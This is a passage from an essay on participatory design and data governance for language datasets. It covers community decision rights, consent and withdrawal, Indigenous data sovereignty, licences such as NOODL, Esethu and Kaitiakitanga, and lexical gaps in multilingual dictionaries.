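Participatory design, the idea that people should help design the technology they live with, grew out of projects in the 1970s that joined researchers with Scandinavian trade unions, when workers feared that computers would replace them or make their skills worthless. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, stress mutual learning, in which designers studied the work and workers studied what the technology could do. The workers also had power of their own. Pandey and Saxena point to the UTOPIA project, which produced a legal agreement backed by a union's authority, so management could not simply ignore the workers' input.

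American corporations adopted the methods in the 1970s and 1980s for a different reason. According to Birhane and colleagues, they wanted better office products at lower cost. Asking users helped achieve this, but the users had little say in anything else. Data & Society (2023) describes another origin, participatory action research, in which communities identify the problem and researchers follow their lead. That tradition is closer to what a dataset builder needs at this stage because it does not assume the researcher already knows what to build.

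In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein offered a way to tell these practices apart, a ladder of citizen participation with eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials manage people instead of listening to them. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, people get information or a hearing but can't make anyone act on what they say. They can change the outcome only on the top three: partnership, delegated power and citizen control. Arnstein called participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

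In a dataset project, an email announcing the plan would be informing, and a workshop would be consultation. A seat on an advisory board that the builder can overrule would be placation. The project is a partnership if the builder cannot release the data without the speakers' agreement, and it is under citizen control if the speakers' own association runs it.

A community might control the release of a dataset but have no say over its categories, so placing the whole project on a single rung of the ladder would be misleading. A higher rung is also not always better for the community. Running a project takes up people's evenings and weekends, and some communities would rather have a veto and otherwise be left alone.

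### What the reviews found

In their conceptual critique *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned against "participation-washing", calling an extractive project participatory to make it look democratic. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling pictures, from participation as consultation, in short workshops, and participation as justice, meaning long partnerships on fair terms. ImageNet, a picture collection, shows why the distinction is needed. Birhane and colleagues note that its makers used more than 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check roughly 14 million images. Very few datasets have had more participants, but these workers sorted pictures and had no say in what the collection was for.

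Later reviews looked at how much power participants get. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers that called their own approach participatory and interviewed 12 of the authors. Most projects consulted people about particular details but did not let them make the main decisions. The researchers often wanted to go further but lacked the time or money, and some used proxies, meaning other people or even software, in place of those affected. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, applied Arnstein's ladder to recent research and also found that most of it informs or consults participants. They noted that papers are often too vague for readers to tell how much power anyone had. We should therefore be cautious about all such counts, since the reviewers are grading what researchers wrote about their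 projects.

Companies seem to do no better. *Going public* (2023) reports interviews with practitioners about participation in commercial AI labs. The practitioners thought it worthwhile, but described it as expensive, scattered across the company and unrewarded. It gave participants no power to decide anything.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. It classes 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only 6 as public consultation. These counts do not show that mere consultation has become rare, because the atlas includes only projects whose public documents describe some way for affected people to influence decisions. Many of the projects that earlier reviewers criticised would probably have failed that test. Mushkani also says that the atlas is not a census. The searches were mainly in English and German,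 and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

The atlas is more useful for showing when people get a say. Of its projects, 85 documented participation in formulating the problem, 72 in governance and 57 in evaluation, though a project could count at more than one stage. Only 37 documented it in data collection, and 16 in training a model. Dozens of projects therefore report asking people what the problem is, which at least shows that the demand isn't utopian.

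Pandey and Saxena try to explain why so much consultation changes little with what they call the legibility trap. Public institutions have to show that they consulted, and they do so with attendance counts, summaries of feedback and compliance reports. The institutions choose these categories before the first meeting. A request for better data security fits the categories, but "do not build this" does not, so the most serious objections tend to disappear from the record.

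Pandey and Saxena base their argument on a close reading of 22 documents about Allegheny County and about police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. In 2020 the campaigner Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that the city was using racially biased facial recognition on its Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councillor replied that victims of crime wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the reply treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference among others. They may be right, but the council could have fully understood the charge and still voted the same way, and we can't determine which happened from the documents alone. The method also depends heavily on interpretation, and all three cases are American.

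Oakland's campaigners got further, because they secured a law. The city council must approve new surveillance technology before the police acquire it, and must first consider the advice of a privacy commission independent of the police. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions that made the difference:

- the law contained a binding "no" before any particular consultation began;
- the reviewing body stood outside the institution it reviewed;
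- the institution had to justify its plan, instead of residents having to prove harm;
- it had to report every year.

Even this only partly worked. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the city of withholding documents the members had asked for.

A dataset builder could easily fall into this trap. The builder might send speakers a form asking which recording times suit them and whether they prefer a voucher or cash, then report a high response rate without having given any of them a chance to object to the project.

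### Sharing out the decisions

A builder who wants to avoid this can start by listing the decisions to be made, mainly about the dataset's purpose, categories, sources, release and conditions for stopping. Each needs a decision right, which is the recognised power to settle the question, including the power to refuse. A promise to "involve the community" assigns none of these rights, so by default they all stay with the builder.

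The next problem is finding the people. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers. In most projects the researchers did the recruiting themselves, usually through organisations. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks, and cold calls had mixed results. One described a colleague who emailed dozens of local nonprofits and got no collaborations. Organisations bring contacts and trust, but also their own idea of who belongs to the community. It would be sensible to recruit through both a few organisations and an open call, fill some places by lot, and let the first members name people the builder has missed.

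The builder should pay these people for meetings as well as recordings, and pay the partner organisations for their staff's time. The fee should be the same whether the group approves or rejects the project, so that the builder isn't paying for approval. In a survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, more than 67 per cent of respondents said that at least once they had not received proper credit for their work, whether as money or as authorship. Some had been offered company merchandise for months of labour, or told that helping speakers of the language was reward enough. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey, but the practice clearly exists.

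Finally, the builder has to decide when objections are binding. A refusal before recording starts wastes some planning time, but nobody can recall the copies other people have once the dataset is released. The builder therefore needs to allow a veto before recording starts and again just before release.

Suppose a university wants to record 200 hours of a small regional language so that a clinic's telephone line can understand its callers. It recruits a panel of twelve speakers, six of them by lot. The two sides might agree on the following:

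| Decision | Who settles it | When an objection binds |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: the clinic's telephone line only | Panel and university, each with a veto | Before recording starts, and again if anyone proposes another use |
| Categories: dialects and personal details to note | Panel; each speaker may leave any detail blank | Before the first session; for personal details, at any time |
| Sources: which kinds of conversation to record | Panel sets limits; each speaker chooses her topics | At any moment during a recording |
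| Release: who receives copies | Panel, by a two-thirds vote; each speaker for her own voice | Before any copy leaves the university |
| Stopping: whether to end the project | Panel, by simple majority | At a yearly review, or at a meeting any three members call |

The table combines group and individual rights so that the panel can refuse a release that would expose everyone but cannot release a particular woman's voice without her consent. Other voting thresholds would be defensible, though requiring unanimity would let one member block what the other eleven want, and a simple majority might override a minority with more to fear.

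The university might object that it pays for everything and could end up with nothing. That risk is real, but the panel's right to refuse would mean little if it never stopped a project. The university keeps its own veto over the purpose, so the panel cannot make it build something it considers harmful. The university can also choose the microphones without consulting the panel.

### Who decided what in three projects

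Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a platform that the Hula community built to collect translations. The idea came from a WhatsApp group whose members were discussing how slow Bible translation was and wondered whether AI could speed it up. A member with a technical background built the platform with AI coding tools, for less than 20 dollars in technical costs. The group's administrators became the platform's reviewers. So far, 77 translators and 4 reviewers have produced more than 12,000 English-Hula sentence pairs.

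The community also worked out how to pay translators. Members in the cities, who tend to have more money and fewer chances to speak Hula, contribute to a fund that pays translators 0.10 kina per sentence. Most of the translators are in the village. The platform later added voice recording, partly because some elders are more comfortable speaking Hula than writing it.

Olewale and colleagues judge a project by who started it, who designed it, who runs it daily and who governs the data. They place their own project at level five, the highest, and six others between levels two and four. One of the six, on the Meher and Woirata languages, reached level three because community members ran the daily work but outsiders designed the project. The scale therefore distinguishes doing the work from deciding what the work is. The team graded its own project on its own scale, but its account of who did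 what is specific enough to support the grade.

Community control has not resolved every problem with the Hula dataset. One administrator imports the English sentences and exports the results, and four people approve the translations. Because every item starts in English, a distinction that only Hula makes will appear only if a translator happens to add it, as with the single slot for "cousin". Translators have asked to enter more than one Hula version of a sentence. The people who could grant the request are in the same group chat, which is an advantage over having to write to a company abroad.

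Masakhane, a network for African language technology, shared decisions among far more people. Birhane and colleagues describe more than 400 participants in over 20 countries, with no entry requirements and no fixed roles. Members voted on public meeting agendas, and speakers of the languages collected the texts, built the models and judged the output. One project produced translation benchmarks from English into 39 African languages. Participants could veto or object during the work, but they had much less control over what happened after release. A company can use the results to improve its products, give nothing back, and become the accepted authority on the languages. The Māori speakers avoided this by keeping their recordings, but they gave up the wider research that open data allows.

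Sheppard and colleagues offer a set of questions for people who might collect queer speech, which they have not yet done themselves. They begin with whom the project serves and who is left out. Some questions cover things builders often forget, such as how a speaker can later withdraw a recording or update it if her gender identity changes. They also ask which choices need group consensus and which belong to the individual, but leave the answer to each project. They do not directly ask whether there should be a dataset at all. All four researchers list Meta's AI research lab as an affiliation, and a community that took up the framework with a company of that size would want that question answered first.

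A team can share an identity with its contributors and still leave them out of decisions. StammerTalk's founders and contributors stammer, but Sheppard and colleagues point out that the core team designed the project without the people who then supplied their voices.

### An elite in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò doubts that bringing affected people into the room achieves much. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020), he argues that those who get there are rarely typical of the group they seem to represent. A Black professor at a seminar has usually had advantages that most Black people have not, and colleagues who defer to him on questions of race may be deferring to an elite. Táíwò also thinks that deference can be a way to avoid responsibility. When officials insisted that the water in Flint, Michigan, was safe, residents needed the lead removed, which respectful attention to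 their stories would not have achieved. They made more progress by working with scientists who tested the water.

The evidence on participation supports his first worry. Birhane and colleagues observe that invitations to participate usually miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. Sheppard and colleagues say that most members of Queer in AI, a group they might recruit from, come from richer countries and speak English. An uglier precedent is British colonial Africa in the 1920s, where administrators ruled through local chiefs and presented the arrangement as participation.

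A defender of shared decisions can answer that without them, an even smaller elite usually decides. If the university drops its panel because twelve speakers can't represent a region, the decision goes back to a few researchers who may not speak the language. Choosing panel members by lot, paying them for their time and holding meetings in the language they speak all widen the group. Limited terms also help, as does requiring members to report back to other speakers, who can then complain about them. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it, because someone still has to decide who is included in the lottery.

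The panel can hold a decision right without the university deferring to it on everything. The university should say so when it thinks the panel is wrong about what a speech recogniser can do, and the panel should be equally able to question the university's claims. This is closer to the partnership in Flint than to a seminar where everyone agrees with the one Black professor.

Táíwò's demand for results is harder to meet. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said software they had made for nonprofit partners was no longer in use. Some of the partners had gained in other ways, such as better data collection, but a good process doesn't guarantee a lasting product. The panel and the university could at least agree beforehand on what would count as success, such as a minimum share of callers whose speech the clinic's line recognises correctly, and stop the project if it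 doesn't reach that. If the clinic has too few nurses to answer the calls, they should probably ask for more nurses instead of a dataset.

### Participation and web-sized corpora

All these examples are small. Developers train large language models on text from more web pages than any panel can read. At a minute per page, reading a billion pages would take more than 8,000 working years. Sloane and colleagues see a deeper conflict, because companies want products that spread to new places without new costs, while meaningful partnership has to begin again in each place. Elmqvist and colleagues concede that training the largest models involves barriers of money and scale that "no community-based process can realistically overcome", and they concentrate on systems built on top of such models.

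People can share in decisions about a corpus without reading every page. A panel could look at a few hundred examples, then decide which kinds of site to leave out or whether a filter may discard a whole dialect. Large projects can also divide the work by language. Masakhane covered dozens of languages by letting speakers of each do their own work. A corpus in a hundred languages could likewise have a panel for each, which a billion-dollar training budget could pay for.

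Another possibility is to let software extend the judgements of a small group. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, had residents of Montréal rate photographs of streets for qualities such as accessibility and inclusivity. A model trained on their ratings then predicted scores for about 45,000 more images. Judging pictures of one city is much easier than judging the written record of half the world. Even so, the residents agreed less about inclusivity than about features they could see, and using a model to score more images doesn't resolve that disagreement. This approach also brings back the danger of treating a few people as if they spoke for everyone like them.

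None of these replies fully answers the objection when the decision concerns the whole corpus. If a company asks whether it may train on everything people have posted in public, the affected group is most of the people online, and no panel could speak for them. Elmqvist and colleagues report a proposal to give communities control over field-specific layers between the general model and its uses, but the company would already have gathered the text by then. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation run by private companies should not replace democratic politics, and that seems right here. A legislature can require permission or forbid certain uses for everyone at once, and voters can remove legislators if they dislike the result. Builders of smaller datasets have less excuse for waiting for legislation, since they can usually find the people concerned and ask them.

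## Agreeing consent, licences and returns

Speakers usually agree to contribute to a dataset for a particular purpose, such as the clinic's telephone line, but a recording can outlast that purpose by decades, and anyone with a copy can train new software on it. The speakers and the builder therefore need to agree on what later users may do with the recordings, what those users owe the speakers in return, and how a speaker can withdraw a recording.

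### Who decides what the recordings mean

Even if speakers receive a fair price for the data they made, as a property view would require, they could still suffer a loss that the Māori technologist Amber Craig described at the Indigenous Tech Summit in November 2026. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*, quotes her warning that companies will take Māori data abroad and "sell it back to our own people", promising to tell them about their own knowledge and ancestry.

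Suppose a pronunciation app treats one district's vowels as mistakes. Learners there would conclude that their grandparents speak badly, even if those grandparents had supplied some of the recordings. The grandparents would be mere sources in Fricker's sense, because they provided the evidence but had no say in how others interpreted it. A right to refuse such uses, or to have errors corrected, would give them that say, but a fee alone would not.

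Property law may also give control to the wrong person. In many countries the rights in a sound recording belong to whoever arranged it, usually the dataset builder, and nobody owns the language itself. The purpose of collecting the data matters too. Baysa, Lopez and Fred write in *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (2026) that the Tucson Indian Center, which serves Native people in the Arizona city, for years collected nearly all its data to answer other people's questions.

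### CARE and OCAP

Data sovereignty is a people's authority to govern the collection, storage and use of data about them or from them. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance set out what this requires in 2019, in the CARE principles. According to *IKTRACE* (2026), they address gaps in existing data standards. The widely used FAIR principles, for example, ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but not that anyone in particular should benefit. The CARE principles are, in substance:

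- collective benefit: data systems should work in ways that let Indigenous peoples benefit from the data;
- authority to control: others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights and interests in the data, and their authority over it;
- responsibility: people who work with the data must show how its use supports Indigenous self-determination and collective benefit;
- ethics: Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing should be the main concern at every stage of the data's life.

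First Nations in Canada had already agreed on four principles of their own in 1998, known as OCAP:

- ownership: a community owns its information collectively, much as a person owns personal information;
- control: the community may seek control over every stage of research and information management that affects it;
- access: its members must be able to get information about themselves wherever it is, and the community decides who else may see it;
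- possession: the community physically holds the data, which helps it defend its ownership.

KSL's *A First Nation community in Canada is using a data center* (2026) describes how Wiikwemkoong, a First Nation of about 4,000 people in Ontario, is taking physical possession of its data. It has installed a data centre the size of a one-car garage and is moving its files there from a Microsoft site in Toronto. The files include videos of people speaking their Anishinaabe language. The same servers hold residents' health data and security camera footage. Residents still need protection as individuals, because keeping outsiders away from the data doesn't settle what the First Nation's own government may do with it.

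A community also can't govern data that it doesn't know about, and a university whose tapes are unlabelled doesn't know whom to ask about them. Brown, West and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* that Māori authority over research data depends on findability as well as governance and lasting relationships.

None of these principles specifies which licence a builder should use. *It's how you do things that matters* (2024) compares CARE with Māori and Australian principles, and describes a continuing tension between keeping control of language data and taking part in technology that could help revive the language. Two communities that take CARE equally seriously could reach opposite decisions about releasing their recordings.

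### Consent from a person and from a people

A woman who records a traditional story can consent to the use of her voice, but the story may belong to her whole community, so the dataset builder may also need the community's consent. A few recorded sentences about the weather hardly need a council's approval, but thousands might, because a company could use them to build a speech recogniser for the language.

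Te Hiku Media, the Māori radio station behind the 300 hours of recordings, separates the learner's decision to share a recording from the station's decisions about its use in its pronunciation app, Rongo. The app processes recordings on the learner's device, and the station receives nothing unless the learner chooses to share. By sharing, the learner makes Te Hiku Media the kaitiaki, or guardian, of the recording and the scores the app gave it. The station may then use both to improve its software, but only for purposes that fit its values and help revive, preserve and promote the language.

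*NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes how people who had helped create DhoNam, a Dholuo speech dataset in Kenya, chose its licence in a series of workshops. This is much better than asking them to sign a form that nobody has explained. But nearly all of the about five million Dholuo speakers were absent, so it is more accurate to call this the contributors' consent than the community's. Legislators can help by recognising the wider community's authority. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) gives the example of Colombia, where Law 1381 recognises the right of Indigenous communities to control their intellectual property, including language data.

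### Taking a recording back

Consent forms often promise that a speaker can withdraw at any time. The builder can easily keep this promise while the recording is on one computer, but not after someone has trained a model on it. Deleting the recording then doesn't change the model. Training adjusts millions of numbers slightly in response to each recording, and nobody can identify which ones contain a particular speaker's voice.

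At that point, withdrawal could mean any of the following:

- the builder stops giving out the recording;
- the builder asks everyone who has a copy to delete it;
- developers leave it out the next time they train a model;
- developers stop using the models they have already trained on it.

Speakers who withdraw a recording may well expect its influence to be removed from models already trained on it, but this is the form of withdrawal they are least likely to get. Researchers have worked on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove that influence without retraining a whole model. One method splits the data into, for example, 20 parts and trains a separate model on each, so a withdrawal means retraining only one of them. But each model then learns from only a twentieth of the data, a serious loss if the whole corpus lasts 40 hours. Quicker methods only approximate the effect of retraining,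 and it is hard to check how much influence remains.

When speakers withdraw their recordings, developers of small models can often retrain without them. Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues ran all the experiments in *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) on a single graphics processor. A developer working at that scale could promise to retrain every six months without any withdrawn recordings. A company that has trained on millions of hours of speech is unlikely to retrain its model when one speaker withdraws her recordings.

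An irrevocable licence can also contradict a consent form that lets speakers withdraw at any time. An honest form might say that speakers can withdraw completely until a certain date, and that after it the builder will drop their recordings from new versions but can't recall copies already shared or models already trained. This is less reassuring, but speakers would know what they were agreeing to.

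### Four licences

About 465,000 people speak Puno Quechua in Peru, where schools teach almost entirely in Spanish. Huaman and colleagues ran a recording campaign there in January and February 2026 with a local university and a community group. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. The team released the corpus, which it says totals 66 hours, on Mozilla's Data Collective platform under CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows.

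The team chose CC0 before recording began, which is at least better than choosing it afterwards. Under CC0, anyone may use the recordings for any purpose, including in a closed commercial product, without giving credit or anything else in return. The licence therefore has no conditions to enforce, although privacy law still applies. Contributors did get certificates and vouchers from the project.

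Te Hiku Media keeps far more control. In 2013 elders resolved to nurture the Māori language as spoken in their region and to use new technology to keep it alive, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. The station later wrote several Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers language software that other programs can use. People may get access if their intentions fit tikanga (Māori customs and protocols). Kukutai (2024) notes that the licence prohibits using the software for surveillance, tracking or building Māori corpora. Under Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, people remain the guardians of the recordings they upload.

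Users of these tools are obliged mainly to behave in certain ways, rather than to pay a fixed fee. The station judges whether they have done so, and can refuse access to anything it hasn't released. This is probably the strongest enforcement of the four, because the station doesn't have to find the offender and go to court. It has also turned down companies that wanted to buy its recordings. But the system depends on a few people's time. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) says that the station can't respond to every request and gives priority to Indigenous communities and those who support them. The station also calls the licence "living", so the terms may change, which is a risk for anyone building a product on its tools.

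The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino led the work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), released in 2024. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) explains the reason for the licence with a story based on conversations with African researchers. Four friends and their collaborators create a dataset in 20 languages, and their funder releases it under CC0. A global technology company turns it into a translation tool that local schools can't afford. Everyone had the same permission to use the dataset, but the company had the computers and staff to use it first. The paper compares this to a South African Constitutional Court case about copyright and blind readers, in which the court held that a rule can be unfair because it treats people in different situations alike.

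NOODL therefore sets different terms for different countries. Users in developing countries, meaning any that the World Bank does not class as high-income, pay nothing but must share adapted versions under the same licence and keep them within developing countries. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider chooses, such as money, access to computers or an equal part in a joint project. Everyone must credit the contributors. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by the Kenyan research centre that helped develop the licence, says that anyone who breaks the terms loses permission automatically but can regain it by correcting the breach within 30 days. For users in developing countries, the permission is otherwise irrevocable.

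A dataset's provider is responsible for enforcing its terms. Okorie and Omino admit that once the dataset is public, the provider may be unable to trace people who break those terms, let alone sue them. They want governments to set and enforce a standard for AI developers instead.

Tarkowski points out that the country rule also puts China in the lenient group, although some of the largest AI companies are there. If the World Bank reclassified China, those companies would have a five-year grace period. It is also unclear what a local business may sell. Okorie and Omino, like CIPIT, write that users in developing countries can sell products only outside those countries, but Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence. On the stricter reading, a company in Nairobi couldn't sell a Dholuo transcription service to Kenyans, the people most likely to want one.

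The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, avoids this problem by charging only some businesses. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to ten hours of isiXhosa read aloud by eight speakers. Researchers and other non-commercial users anywhere may use the recordings if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which the data partners waive for African companies. A company counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must pay for more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language.

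The returns may be much smaller than Rajab and colleagues suggest. They project that reinvested fees could turn the ten hours into 893 within a year. They start with monthly revenue equal to 1 per cent of the dataset's original cost and let it grow by 20 per cent a quarter:

3 × (1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.728) = 16.1 per cent of the original cost

At the same cost per hour, that would buy about 1.6 more hours of speech. Reaching 893 hours would take far more customers or much cheaper recording. The curators remain the dataset's stewards and are the ones who can pursue a company that doesn't pay. The speakers received a fair rate for recording, but they seem to depend on the curators to spend the proceeds as promised.

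### Labels without legal force

Some communities want to explain their rules for a recording even if they can't enforce them. The organisation Local Contexts provides Traditional Knowledge labels for this. A community might use a label to tell listeners that they should credit a certain family, that a song belongs to one season, or that only women should hear it. The community adapts the wording and can add text in its own language. Museums and universities can't apply the labels on a community's behalf, but they can use a notice to tell visitors that Indigenous people may have rights in the material.

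The Passamaquoddy of Maine and New Brunswick have put labels on wax-cylinder recordings from 1890 at the Library of Congress, including one that means "This is not sold". The labels put the community's account beside the recording, which a licence seldom does. But they create no legal duty, and they are lost if somebody copies only the sound into a training set. They mainly help people who want to behave well but don't know how, so a dataset builder who expects some users to ignore them will also need a licence.

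### Openness against control

The Quechua project is a good argument for openness. Its model with the best average results needs about 2 gigabytes of memory and could run on ordinary hardware, while a much larger general model needs about 30. On a short test of radio and social media clips, the small model got 27.4 per cent of words wrong and the large one 23.7 per cent. The large model was also free to use, and Huaman and colleagues used it to transcribe 30 of their 66 hours of audio automatically. They note that Siminchik, one of the best-known earlier Quechua corpora, has never been open to the public, so other researchers couldn't build on it in the same way.

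Restrictions may also fail to stop the companies they are aimed at. Te Hiku Media kept its recordings, but in 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that handles Māori and was trained on audio from the internet. A licence can protect particular recordings but not the language. It may not even protect the recordings in countries such as Japan, where copyright law lets developers copy most material for machine learning. Honest users still have to deal with the paperwork. Someone who merges a NOODL dataset with an Esethu one may be unable to publish the result, because each licence requires adaptations to be released under its own terms.

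Defenders of control reply that they never opposed sharing. Tarkowski quotes Omino as saying of the communities she worked with that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". When Māori leaders published a framework for AI in October 2025, Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works on Māori data governance, described data sovereignty as "not about restriction" but about distinction in a global market (RNZ, *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). Te Hiku Media adds in its licences that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from public goods, so opening everything mainly helps people who already have those resources.

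Some evidence suggests that better licences would lead to more sharing. Rajab and colleagues mention a project in Oshindonga, a dialect of the Oshiwambo language, whose creators translated more than 5,000 sentences into English but could not release them for lack of an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made the data. Often the speakers don't get to choose the licence. According to Tarkowski, funders of African datasets typically require CC0. Creative Commons itself now reports concerns that CC0 and its attribution licence sometimes enable extractive uses of African language data. *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech dataset, argues that naming a standard open licence is no longer enough, and that dataset builders should also explain how they are protecting the community's interests.

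By 2026 some Indigenous technologists were relying less on licences and more on controlling where data is stored. Craig wants to bring back data that others have taken about Māori land and water, and to host it on that land. At a gathering in Montréal in July 2026, participants in a training programme presented tools that run inside the community they serve, so nothing leaves the local network. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) quotes the Diné geneticist Krystal Tsosie, who told the gathering that Indigenous data is already going into AI and "the question is whether or not our community governs what it becomes". She also wants community members to set the research questions. Local hosting makes scraping much harder, but somebody has to pay for the servers, and it can't retrieve data that is already public.

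It is too early to tell whether the new licences deliver what they promise. When Tarkowski assessed NOODL in April 2026, it covered only one dataset. Mozilla, which had supported the licence, commissioned the assessment, but Tarkowski openly acknowledges gaps, including how little guidance there is on what counts as a benefit. Rajab and colleagues project Esethu's income but do not report fees received. The argument that equal terms favour the strongest users is convincing, but there is little evidence so far that unequal terms return much to the speakers.

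### Choosing terms for forty hours

Suppose a cooperative of speakers in Kenya has recorded 40 hours of its language at 200 dollars an hour, or 8,000 dollars in all. A German university wants to study the language's tones. A start-up in Nairobi wants to sell transcription to Kenyan clinics, and a large American company wants to add the language to its voice assistant.

| Terms | German university | Nairobi start-up | American company |
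|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 | Free, with no conditions | Free, and may sell its product anywhere | Free, and owes nothing |
| Guardianship, modelled on Te Hiku Media's | Only if the cooperative approves the study | Only if the cooperative approves the service | Only if the cooperative approves; it may refuse outright |
| NOODL | Must first provide a benefit; shares adaptations on the same terms | Free; may be unable to sell in Kenya | Must first provide a benefit; shares adaptations on the same terms |
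| Esethu | Free for research; gives credit and shares adaptations | Needs an agreement, but pays no fee | Needs an agreement and pays a fee |

The cooperative would need permission to reuse the text of Te Hiku Media's licence, though the station's website links to a guide for communities that want to write their own. If it chooses NOODL or Esethu, it should ask a lawyer whether a trained model counts as an adaptation. If a model doesn't count, the American company could share a cleaned-up copy of the recordings and keep its model private.

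Esethu's terms look like the best starting point because they let the university and the start-up begin without paying. If the company paid 16,000 dollars, the cooperative could record another 80 hours at the same rate. But the company might decide that 40 hours of recordings aren't worth negotiating for and use whatever it finds online instead, so the cooperative shouldn't plan its budget around the fee.

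The cooperative could improve on Esethu by giving copies only to named people who sign an agreement, instead of posting a download link. It would then know whom to contact when a speaker withdraws. The agreement could ban attempts to identify speakers and require developers to answer when speakers report that a product gets their language wrong. Answering these reports would cost the company very little, and it would give speakers a say that neither money nor credit provides. The cooperative could also release four of the 40 hours openly, with those speakers' consent, so that any student could start work without asking permission.

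The speakers might still prefer CC0. That is a reasonable choice if they most want dictation on their phones as soon as possible and don't mind who builds it, provided they know they can't revoke the licence.

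## Defining categories and concepts

Before contributors record or label anything, the dataset builder needs a list, such as the meanings a dictionary project asks speakers to find words for or the labels a moderation project uses. Hermeneutical injustice enters most directly at this step, because whatever the list leaves out can't appear in the data.

A lexical gap, such as the lack of a single English word for a mother's sister, is not in itself an injustice. *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons* (Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues, 2022) defines a lexical gap as a concept that speakers of a language can express only by freely combining words, as in "father's elder brother". *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) also counts concepts expressed by a fixed phrase, such as "elder brother", so we can't directly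 compare totals from different projects. An injustice occurs when speakers have a word for a concept, but the dataset builder's list of concepts comes from another language and has no place for it.

### Rice in Swahili and Japanese

Language modelling bias makes speakers of some languages adapt to a technology. It comes from the technology's design, not from a shortage of data. A company that has too little Swahili text can collect more, but more text won't help if the company's dictionary has no way to store a distinction that Swahili makes.

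Many multilingual dictionaries used by software connect languages through WordNet, an English database from Princeton that groups words by meaning. WordNet was a reasonable choice because no similar resource covers so many meanings so precisely. But a dictionary built this way can only hold meanings for which English has a word.

Swahili speakers call uncooked rice *mchele* and cooked rice *wali*. Japanese speakers call uncooked rice *kome*, cooked rice *gohan* and uncooked brown rice *genmai*. The English word "rice" covers all five, so the dictionary works like this:

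1. The builder links both Swahili words to the English meaning "rice".
2. The builder links all three Japanese words to the same meaning.
3. To get from Swahili to Japanese, the software looks up "rice" and offers any Japanese word linked to it.

This produces 2 × 3 = 6 word pairs, three of which (*mchele* with *gohan*, *wali* with *kome*, and *wali* with *genmai*) wrongly match raw rice with cooked. Both languages make the distinction, but matching words through English loses it. As with the single slot for "cousin", recruiting more speakers would not restore it.

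The builder can fix this by replacing "rice" with two meanings, uncooked and cooked, and putting brown rice under the first. The builder then marks both meanings as gaps in English. Swahili *wali* now translates only as Japanese *gohan*, and *mchele* as *kome* or, more loosely, *genmai*.

### Brothers, cousins and word pieces

Translation software that uses English as an intermediary can lose information in the same way. French and Italian both distinguish male from female cousins. When one system translated a French sentence about a woman's marriage into Italian through English, the female cousin became male because the English word "cousin" does not show gender.

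Translating directly from English caused a different error. Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian speakers normally use different words for older and younger brothers. On 20 December 2021, Google Translate used the word for an older brother when translating "My brother is three years younger than me" into these languages, which made all four translations contradictory. The Korean version also implied that the speaker was male. The Russian version was correct because Russian has a general word for "brother". Khishigsuren and colleagues note that a human translator could have worked out the right word from the rest of the sentence.

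That test is almost five years old, and current systems may well get the sentence right, but some recent models still get kinship terms wrong in other tasks. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) asked five open-weight models, which anyone can download, to write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. The prompts specified the relationship, such as "father's elder brother". The best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted term 72 per cent of the time, and the worst, Llama-3.3-70B, 24 per cent. GPT-OSS-120B chose the right term from four options 91 per cent of the time but used it in only 36 per cent of its own messages about the same relationships, so a multiple-choice test would have made it look far more capable.

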